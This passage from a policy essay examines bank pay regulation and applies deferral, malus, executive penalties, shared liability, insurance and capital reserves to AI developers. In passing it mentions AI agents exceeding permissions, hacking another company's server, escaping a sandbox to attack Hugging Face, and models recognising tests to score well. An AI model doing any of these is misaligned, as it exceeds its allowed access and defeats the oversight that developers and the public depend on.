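The increases may have occurred because a larger guaranteed salary works like insurance and makes a cautious executive more willing to take risks. But only nine banks had affected executives, and all banks were adapting to new capital rules at the same time.

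The result also changed between drafts. In April 2018, Colonnello and colleagues reported that banks had begun to move less closely with the market under the cap. That November, they reported that the affected banks had more systematic risk, meaning they moved more closely with the market. In the published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) call their evidence "only suggestive" and report no reduction in risk-taking.

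Regulators have also learned more about pay than about risk from their own reviews. The European Commission reviewed the EU's pay rules in 2016 and thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the bonus cap. The PRA's finding that the cap pushed up salaries was about the form of pay. According to GlobalCapital's *Europe's bonus cap has weakened the banks*, some banks also tried paying "allowances", halfway between salary and bonus, until the European Banking Authority stopped them.

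### A laboratory test of caps and malus

A laboratory experiment can test a cap without these complications. For a 2018 Bank of England study, Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka gave participants different bonus schemes and observed how much risk they took. According to a summary by Colonnello and colleagues, a cap was highly effective at limiting risk, but only if the bonus did not depend on reaching a performance target. Malus also reduced risk-taking, but a target weakened its effect too.

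An invented example shows how a target can defeat a cap. A safe project returns 8% for certain. A risky one has equal chances of returning 20% and losing 10%, so it returns 5% on average. The basic bonus is £10,000 for each percentage point of profit.

| Bonus scheme | Bonus from the safe project | Average bonus from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | £80,000 | £100,000 |
| Cap of £100,000 | £80,000 | £50,000 |
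| Same cap, but no bonus for a return below 10% | £0 | £50,000 |

The safe project pays better under the bonus cap alone, but adding the target reverses this. Most banks use targets, so a regulator who limits the size of bonuses but ignores how employees earn them may achieve little.

The experiment is better evidence about how the rules interact than about how large their effects would be in a bank, where people make decisions over years and care about their careers.

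### When deferral helps and when it backfires

Studies of real banks are more encouraging about deferral than about the cap. *Regulation of Executive Compensation* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2016) found that after Britain introduced a code on bankers' pay in late 2010, British banks deferred more of their bonuses and reduced their risk. Investors initially reacted well to the code, but bank shares fell in response to the EU cap. A later version of the study, cited by Colonnello and colleagues, found that deferral may have made it harder for banks to keep their chief executives. However, banks were still recovering from the crisis, so their risk might have fallen even without the code.

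Deferring pay for longer is not always better. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) analyse how a bank's owners would redesign a manager's contract in response to such requirements. Waiting to pay her lets the owners learn more about whether she managed risk carefully, but she values money less the later it arrives, so they have to promise her more.

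Suppose a manager considers the extra effort of careful work as bad as losing £30,000, and that this effort raises the chance of three years without a serious problem from 80% to 95%. The bank pays her a bonus only if no serious problem appears in that time. If she values £1 in three years at 75p today, the bonus has to be about £267,000 to make her careful, because 0.15 × 0.75 × £267,000 is about £30,000. The bank then pays the bonus 95% of the time, at an average cost of about £253,000.

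Suppose a regulator requires a wait of seven years. Most problems would have appeared in the first three, so the longer wait adds little evidence. Careful work raises the chance of a clean record from 78% to 94%, a difference of 16 points, compared with 15 for the three-year wait. But the manager values £1 in seven years at only 50p, so the bonus has to be £375,000, at an average cost of about £353,000. If her care is worth £300,000 to the owners, they will pay for it with a three-year wait but not with a seven-year wait. They can comply with the rule by dropping the bonus, which leaves her with no financial reason to be careful.

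A moderate deferral requirement can make a manager more careful if she has good offers from other employers. The bank must compete with those offers to keep her, so if it has to defer more of her pay, it must also pay her more. She then has more to lose by being careless, provided that malus or clawback applies. If her other offers are poor, the effect depends on how quickly evidence about her work arrives. In the model, very strict deferral requirements always backfire.

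Deferred pay can create a different problem once a bank is in trouble. In an essay for ProMarket, the economist Hamid Mehran argues that employees who expect to lose their deferred bonuses may take bigger risks to rescue the bank. Those who expect large layoffs have even more reason to gamble, because one big success might save their jobs. He suggests that banks hold deferred bonuses in a fund they can draw on in a crisis, and calculates that such a fund would have covered the shortfall that Silicon Valley Bank tried to fill in early 2023. But employees would still lose their bonuses if the bank used the fund, so they would still have a reason to gamble.

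### Did the reforms give shareholders too much influence?

Bebchuk and Spamann warned in 2009 that restricted shares and shareholder votes on pay could encourage risk. Becht, Bolton and Roell argue in *Bank Governance* (2026) that the post-crisis reforms did encourage risk.

In one example, a bank has $30 of assets and owes $30, so its shares are worth nothing. It can spend $10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. On average, the shareholders gain $7 and the creditors lose $9. A manager whose shares vest in five years has the same reason to approve the project as one whose shares vest tomorrow.

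The main real case is Credit Suisse, which collapsed in March 2023. It had rules for deferring pay and clawing it back, and its shareholders had binding votes on pay. In 2017, shareholder opposition to its pay report reached 40%. The board responded by tying bonuses to the return on shareholders' equity and the book value of the shares instead of the bank's capital strength. It also raised the chief executive's required shareholding from 350,000 to 500,000 shares. Opposition then fell below 20%. In 2021 the bank lost $5 billion when a single client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. The bank had overruled or ignored risk officers who raised concerns.

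The Credit Suisse case fits the argument less well than it first appears. Over ten years, the bank paid more than 33 billion Swiss francs in variable pay while losing 2.1 billion overall. The Swiss regulator found that this pay mainly followed the market and depended only secondarily on the bank's own results. Pay that hardly depends on results does little to align managers' interests with those of shareholders. The bank also had adequate capital until the end, so its owners still had a lot to lose, unlike the owners in the example. Poor risk control could explain the failure without any deliberate gamble by shareholders.

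Some supervisors also defend the reforms. Becht and colleagues acknowledge that some pay committees have added measures of risk to their bonus schemes, and that supervisors have successfully intervened over bonus pools and blocked unsuitable directors, but argue that these successes depended on particular people and may not spread to the whole industry. The study of British pay deferral is harder to dismiss, because it found lower risk across several banks after a reform of the kind Becht and colleagues criticise.

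There is good evidence that shareholders can gain from risk at creditors' expense. American savings banks without shareholders took less risk than those with shareholders. When regulators restricted payouts by large US banks in 2020, the banks' shares fell in value and their debt rose. The pattern reversed when regulators relaxed the restrictions. But weaker shareholder influence doesn't guarantee safety. Germany's state-owned regional banks, whose boards included political appointees with little financial expertise, lost three times as much as its private banks in 2007–2008.

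The evidence supports the conclusion that paying executives in shares does not protect creditors or taxpayers, but it doesn't establish that banks would have been safer without the reforms. Becht and colleagues propose paying executives partly in bonds that lose their value when a bank fails, as $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds did.

### Commissions on mortgages and investments

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American mortgage brokers earned more if they persuaded a borrower to accept a higher interest rate than she qualified for. On a $200,000 loan, for example, a lender might pay the broker an extra $2,000 for a rate half a percentage point higher, which would cost the borrower about $1,000 more a year. The Federal Reserve banned these payments from April 2011, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a fuller rule in 2013.

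Under the rule, lenders cannot base a loan originator's pay on the terms of a loan, such as its interest rate, or on a proxy for those terms. A factor counts as a proxy if it consistently varies with a term of the loan and the originator can change the factor. This definition makes it harder for lenders to avoid the ban by renaming the payment.

However, lenders can still pay originators a fixed percentage of the amount they lend. A mortgage lender could still copy the scheme that Agarwal and Ben-David studied, which rewarded the size and number of loans. Originators paid this way would have a reason to approve bad loans, even though the rule removes a reason to recommend expensive ones.

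The effect on losses is hard to isolate because the riskiest mortgage lending had already collapsed by 2011, and from January 2014 lenders also had to check that borrowers could repay.

Britain went further with investment advice. Since the start of 2013, financial advisers have had to charge their clients directly instead of taking commission from the companies whose products they recommend. A 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority found that sales of products that used to pay high commission had fallen. This suggests that commission had influenced the advice and that the ban changed behaviour.

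The ban left some conflicts of interest in place. Many advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they still earn more if a client invests her savings than if she pays off her mortgage. Several large banks also stopped advising customers with modest savings. Clients who kept their advisers may have received better recommendations, but an overall judgment has to include people who lost access to advice, whose results are much harder to trace. Britain also required advisers to have higher qualifications from 2013, so any improvement in advice may not be due to the ban alone.

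### Wells Fargo's sales targets

A general principle against bad incentives does little if regulators don't act on it. Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, gave branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards, and its slogan called for eight products per household. Staff who missed their targets risked losing their bonuses and sometimes their jobs. Many staff met the targets by opening accounts customers hadn't asked for.

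In September 2016, two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties totalling $185 million on Wells Fargo because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for such conduct. It first estimated that staff might have opened about two million unauthorised accounts, and later raised the estimate to 3.5 million.

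Federal guidance from 2010 that banks should balance risk and reward in incentive pay was in force for most of this period. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Wells Fargo's main supervisor, later reviewed its own performance and found that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints involving gaming of the bank's incentive plans by January 2010, but had not properly investigated the cause. In 2013, the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to sell. Wells Fargo dropped the sales targets only after the penalties in 2016.

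The scandal changed the form of pay and led to one of the largest uses of malus and clawback by any bank. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered more than $130 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the former head of its branch network, Carrie Tolstedt. But it acted after the misconduct had gone on for years. Withholding pay can also lead to a long dispute. Mehran mentions that a later chief executive sued the bank for compensation he said it owed him.

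The dismissals were a better warning than measures of financial risk, which would not have revealed the problem. A company that dismisses about 1,000 people a year for the same kind of offence probably has a problem with its targets as well as its staff. In contrast, the bank first estimated that customers had paid only about $2.6 million in fees on unauthorised accounts, a trivial sum for a bank of its size.

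### Failures that are too rare to count

Researchers can learn a lot about loan defaults because a bank has many of them every year, but bank failures are too rare to study in the same way. Suppose a large bank has a 1 in 200 chance of failing in any year, and a pay rule cuts that chance in half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 9,400 bank-years of data with the rule and the same amount without it. The 45 banks in the bonus-cap study would take about 200 years to produce either set. Even this is optimistic, because banks tend to fail together in a crisis, so each failure adds less information than an independent failure would.

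Studies therefore rely on indirect measures, such as share prices and the cost of insuring a bank's debt, which can fail to reflect a growing danger. According to Becht and colleagues, Credit Suisse's share price mostly followed those of other European banks through several scandals and fell sharply only after customers began withdrawing money faster in October 2022. Prices can also be misleading because a bank's debt might look safer when investors think a government rescue has become more likely, even if the bank's managers are taking more risk.

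Few pay rules stay the same long enough for better evidence to accumulate. Britain had the bonus cap for less than ten years, and regulators shortened the seven-year deferral period before some of the bonuses awarded under it had been fully paid.

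## Applying pay and liability rules to AI developers

Deferral, malus and clawback could apply to the people who train and release AI models, but so far developers have made only general promises about incentives. Some of the banking rules would work badly at a company that pays its staff in private shares and could cause more damage than it can pay for.

### Existing promises about incentives

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on pay. Developers that sign it agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's safety chapter lists signs of such a culture, including that staff who assess and reduce serious risks have enough independence and the right incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. The chapter sets no minimum for deferred pay, and its wording on incentives covers only risk staff, so a developer could pay its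 evaluators in cash and still give its research leads a bonus for launching early. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes a section on risk culture where a developer could explain how it pays both groups.

Developers' published safety policies are weak on who controls risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The median for governance, which includes risk culture, was 20%. Seven policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better in practice. But outsiders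 can't hold a company to a commitment it never wrote down, and the penalty for breaking a written one may be small. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, and it is unclear what counts as a violation.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would make safety cases part of senior managers' performance reviews. IT之家 reports that the reviews would also cover the response to any incident. The aim is to give training teams their own reason to work on safety.

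How much this achieves depends on what else the review rewards. Suppose a manager's bonus of up to $1 million depends 70% on delivery and 30% on safety. Delaying a run to repair its safety case would lower her delivery score from 1 to 0.6 and raise her safety score from 0.5 to 1, so her bonus would fall from $850,000 to $720,000. If the company multiplied the two scores instead of taking their weighted average, the same delay would raise her bonus from $500,000 to $600,000.

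### A sample pay rule

A regulator could require something more definite. The figures in this sample are starting points, not results from research:

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| People covered | Those who approve graders, training runs or releases for frontier models, and their managers up to the chief executive |
| Deferral | 60% of incentive pay for four years, with limits on selling vested shares |
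| Grounds for malus | Bypassing a safety review, overriding a veto, ignoring an urgent alert, or hiding an incident |
| Protection | No malus for an honest mistake that the employee reports promptly |
| Decision-maker | A committee with no financial interest in launches, which publishes its reasons |
| Safety evaluators | Fixed cash pay, with penalties only for falsifying or hiding results |

### Who takes the risks

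American regulators proposed applying pay rules to anyone who could commit 0.5% of a bank's core capital. An AI developer's closest equivalent to capital is computing power, so a rule might cover anyone who can commit 1% of the company's yearly budget for training compute. That would include research leads and the people who approve large runs. It would miss an engineer who spends ten minutes changing a grader, even though that change might affect the model more than doubling the budget would.

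The sample rule therefore applies to people based on what they approve. Hundreds of employees may write tasks and graders, and deferring all their pay would be expensive and mostly pointless. It is enough to cover whoever approves each grader for use in training, which the developer's version records can show. A company could try to avoid the rule by having a junior employee approve everything, so the rule also covers managers further up the chain.

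Safety evaluators need different rules. An evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model puts the public at risk, but if she lost her bonus whenever a model she cleared caused harm, she could protect herself by failing every model. Her colleagues would soon stop listening to her. Paying her in cash avoids rewarding her for a launch, and penalizing her only for dishonesty leaves her free to give her real opinion.

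### The problem of shares that staff already own

Deferring this year's bonus does little to someone who already owns a fortune in shares. Suppose a research lead has $40 million of vested shares and $15 million of deferred pay, fixed in dollars. An early release has a 90% chance of raising the share price by 10% and a 10% chance of causing a serious incident that mostly hurts outsiders and leaves the price unchanged. If an incident costs her all the deferred pay, the release is still worth

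0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 15 = +$2.1 million

to her. If the company could also cancel her vested shares, the result would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 55 = −$1.9 million, and she would have a reason to wait. That assumes that the company always acts. If it cancelled her pay and shares after only half of such incidents, she would again gain from the early release, by $0.85 million.

Taking away shares that employees already own would invite lawsuits. A regulator could instead apply the rule to new share awards and limit how quickly covered staff can sell shares they already own. Private companies are well placed to impose this limit because they usually control when employees can sell. The limit would need to be in the contracts before a company lists its shares, as Anthropic has filed to do. The SEC's clawback rule for listed companies would not help with faulty models because it covers only faulty financial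 accounts.

Private shares also have no daily price. A bank's shares may fall within hours of bad news, which automatically reduces the value of deferred pay, but a private developer's valuation may not change until its next share sale, months after an incident. Fixing the amount at risk in dollars solves part of this problem.

Four years is a compromise. Developers replace their models quickly, so much of the evidence about a release should arrive sooner than it does for a long-term loan. But criminals could keep using a stolen model for years, and a developer might train later models on the model's output. Freezing payments during an investigation would cover some late discoveries without making everyone wait longer to be paid.

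A developer that adopted this rule alone could lose staff to competitors. Developers that agreed on pay terms among themselves might break competition law, so the rule would have to come from a government.

### What should cost someone a bonus

Making harm the trigger for malus would be simplest, but it would penalize people for bad luck, miss reckless decisions that turned out well, and discourage reporting. Suppose an engineer with $200,000 of deferred pay discovers that her agent has broken into another company's server, and there is a 10% chance of anyone else finding out. If every incident triggers malus, reporting it costs her $200,000, while silence costs her $20,000 on average. For silence to cost more, she would have to lose over $2 million if caught. If prompt reporting lets her keep her pay, reporting costs her nothing and is the better choice however small the chance of discovery.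 Like credit for stopping in training, this exemption remains effective when detection is poor.

An exemption should not protect someone who knowingly overrode a veto. Without that protection, she would have a reason to hide the override, so the rule also depends on her colleagues being willing to report it.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a process that lets any OpenAI employee flag a suspected incident. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had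 dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Staff who are unsure why the researchers were dismissed may fear for their own jobs and flag fewer incidents.

Mowshowitz wants developers to record an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This rule is good for learning about models, but it would backfire as a trigger for malus, because managers could protect their bonuses by monitoring less.

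Paying bonuses for good safety results has a similar problem. If a bonus depends on how rarely a model exceeds its permissions in tests, a manager can earn it with a model that behaves better or with one that is better at recognising tests. An outside body could keep some tests secret, but a capable model may recognise those too. Using test results to decide whether a launch can go ahead is safer than rewarding managers for high scores.

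Another possible repair is to reward accurate forecasts. A manager might state the probability *f* of an event and receive

bonus = $1 million × (1 − (*f* − *o*)²),

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her average bonus is highest when she states her honest estimate. This could work for common problems, such as whether a model will exceed its permissions in a given week of testing. It fails for rare disasters. A manager who believes the chance is 1% but claims it is 0.1% loses only $81 on average, far less than she might gain from an earlier launch.

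### Who applies the rule

The managers who want a launch should not decide whether it broke the rules. Giving that decision to a safety department helps only if the department is independent. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research departments under a new vice president in July 2026. If the head of the merged department decided when to apply malus, the same person would oversee the research and punish mistakes in it.

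A board committee would be better placed to decide who loses pay. OpenAI already has one that may oversee safety decisions. But Wells Fargo's board took back executives' pay only after years of misconduct and a public scandal, so a regulator should be able to start a case itself. The regulator could also require the committee to publish an explanation whenever one of the listed events occurred and nobody lost pay.

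Outsiders could help establish the facts, though they currently lack the access to do it alone. Boise State Public Radio reports that when an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Someone reporting a manager for hiding an incident would want to speak without the company's involvement. The outsiders would also need rules against conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's protocols for its current assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

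There could be many cases. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has ruled on these claims, but if they are even partly right, a committee that met twice a year could not keep up with the cases.

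Even a well-run committee could not compensate victims by withholding pay. Taking $55 million from a research lead would cover about 0.01% of $500 billion in damage. Malus could still change her decision, because it only has to outweigh what she stands to gain from the launch. Making the company bear more of the damage requires other tools.

### Penalties for negligent executives

A government can also penalise executives without relying on their contracts. *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) proposes a civil penalty for bank executives whose negligence materially increases the likelihood of a collapse. The baseline penalty would be five years' total pay, and it could triple for gross negligence or crime. Companies commonly buy insurance that covers executives' legal costs and settlements, so the law would forbid that insurance from covering the penalty.

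The proposal suits AI developers in that it applies whether or not a company's shares trade publicly. Only about 14% of American banks are listed, and Logue and colleagues object that many reforms of bankers' pay assume they all are. They also want certain events to start the process automatically. The FDIC can already pursue executives for gross negligence but has not done so in a way that deters others.

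In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion had a 90% chance of gaining $20 billion from an early release and a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Consider two people who could stop that release:

| | Senior manager | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $2 million | $5 million |
| Shares in the company | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected gain on shares from the release | $80,000 | $80 million |
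| Penalty of five years' pay | $10 million | $25 million |
| Expected cost of the penalty | $1 million | $2.5 million |

The penalty would deter the manager even if courts found negligence in only one disaster in eight. It would barely affect the founder, even if it were tripled. Penalties for founders would have to depend on the value of their shares instead of their yearly pay. The manager may not have $10 million, but her deferred pay would provide at least some money to collect.

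Regulators would also need a different trigger. A bank's collapse is easy to see, but an AI developer can cause a disaster and remain in business, so the process could start after severe harm or a critical safety incident instead. Negligence would be harder to judge than in banking because AI developers have few established practices. But a standard based on whether an executive materially increased the likelihood of disaster would not require proof that a particular training reward caused it.

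### Making competitors share the cost

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer could not pay for all the damage it was liable for, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which the surviving companies help pay the claims of one that fails.

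Suppose the developer in the example has four competitors, each worth $100 billion, and they split the excess equally. In a disaster, the developer would pay its full $100 billion and the competitors would pay the remaining $400 billion. The developer's owners would still expect to gain $8 billion from the early release. But each competitor would expect to lose $10 billion, for a total of $40 billion, which equals the expected harm that previously fell on the public. The competitors would therefore have a strong reason to offer the developer help with safety, or to pay it to wait.

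The scheme would also give each developer a reason to share its safety tools, because making competitors' models safer would reduce its own expected bill.

A company might take more risks if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's main answer is to make it spend all its own money first. He worries that this could destroy a developer that was about to make an important safety discovery, so he also considers a lower threshold for other companies to contribute, with their contributions treated as loans that the releasing company would have to repay.

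The formula for riskiness is a bigger weakness, because two developers with the same computing power and revenue would pay the same share even if only one of them rewarded its models for breaking permissions. Outside inspections could correct this. Mowshowitz says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, which might be able to organise the inspections. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting safety agreements from competition law, but the exemption would have to be narrow because competitors could use safety as an excuse to delay a product that threatened their sales.

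All of this depends on courts holding the first company liable. The five companies in the example also could not pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout argues that insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's efforts to prevent them outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse coverage, or fund safety research. But insurers competing for customers may charge too little, or settle for paperwork that protects them in court.

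He therefore recommends a narrow mandate. It would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the developers it covers. A developer could not meet the mandate with an insurer it wholly owned, because it would then be insuring itself. A single insurer could learn from all the developers, and none of them could escape its conditions by switching to a more lenient competitor.

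Insurance is meant to correct overconfidence as well as inability to pay. A founder may sincerely believe that the chance of disaster is one in a million, but an insurer that has to pay the claim has a reason to check. But premiums alone would be a weak signal, because they reflect only the insured part of the loss. Suppose a better reward design would cut the chance of the $500 billion disaster from 10% to 5%. This would save the public an average of $25 billion, but the fair premium for $20 billion of cover would fall by only $1 billion. The insurer's interest in preventing the disaster is also limited, because it would pay at most $20 billion. To secure the better design, the insurer would have to make it a condition of cover, and the law would have to stop the developer from operating without cover.

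Premiums are also hard to set when there are no past disasters to count. Trout looks to how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism and other catastrophes. An insurer with access to training records could distinguish a developer that tests its graders from one that doesn't, even if it could not say exactly how likely a disaster was.

### Capital for dangerous models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so shareholders lose first when loans fail. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to set aside money in proportion to the danger of its models. In the example, the owners would refuse the early release if they had more than $180 billion to lose. They already have $100 billion at stake, so a reserve of just over $80 billion would be enough.

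The money would have to come from shareholders and still be available after a disaster. Anthropic appears to have more than enough cash, but it has already agreed to spend more than its entire cash balance with Amazon and SpaceXAI. Requiring large reserves would also favour the biggest companies, which can raise the money more easily than a careful start-up.

The regulator would need some way to decide which models require more. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offers a possible measure for models that developers use internally:

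exposure = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the amount of computation used in training. *A* measures the model's autonomy and *R* its reach, meaning how many systems and people it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5, has an exposure of 4 × 10²⁵.

A sandbox sharply reduces this score because it limits reach. If *R* falls to 0.01, the exposure is only 8 × 10²³. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had a low score just before they escaped, so Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for the most capable models. Using relative scores is also a problem because no model's *A* would change if every developer doubled its models' autonomy.

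Mehta would also count the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers with better access. With his illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by an independent tester who can only send the model questions count the same as 200 hours by one with full access to the model's internals. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves under pressure.

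Developers with worse scores would mostly face tighter controls instead of holding more cash. They might have to isolate a model from the network, restrict its tools, slow its deployment or pay for more audits. This is a sensible change to the banking model, because holding $80 billion does not stop an agent from escaping. The controls would also tighten when capabilities across the industry were advancing unusually fast. But Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, and a developer in a hurry could decline to join.

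### How the remedies hold up in a race

Each remedy addresses a different distortion:

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Executive penalties | Decision-makers gain from risks that hurt others | Clear triggers, a standard of care, and money to collect |
| Shared liability | Damage exceeds what one company can pay | Reliable courts, mutual inspection, and a narrow exemption from competition law |
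| Compulsory insurance | Developers underestimate rare disasters | A specialised insurer with the power to inspect and refuse cover |
| Capital reserves | Owners have too little to lose | A credible measure of risk, and money that survives a disaster |

Competition can undo the effect of a capital reserve. If falling behind a competitor would cost the developer $40 billion, its owners would choose the early release even if the developer had set aside enough money to pay for all the damage.

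A personal penalty can be a better deterrent under competitive pressure. If waiting made the company fall behind, the senior manager's $1 million of shares would lose $400,000 in value. Approving the release would cost her $920,000 on average if every disaster led to a penalty, so she would still refuse. She would approve it if she expected courts to find negligence in fewer than about 48% of disasters. The founder would approve the release under the same pressure, because waiting would cost him $400 million.
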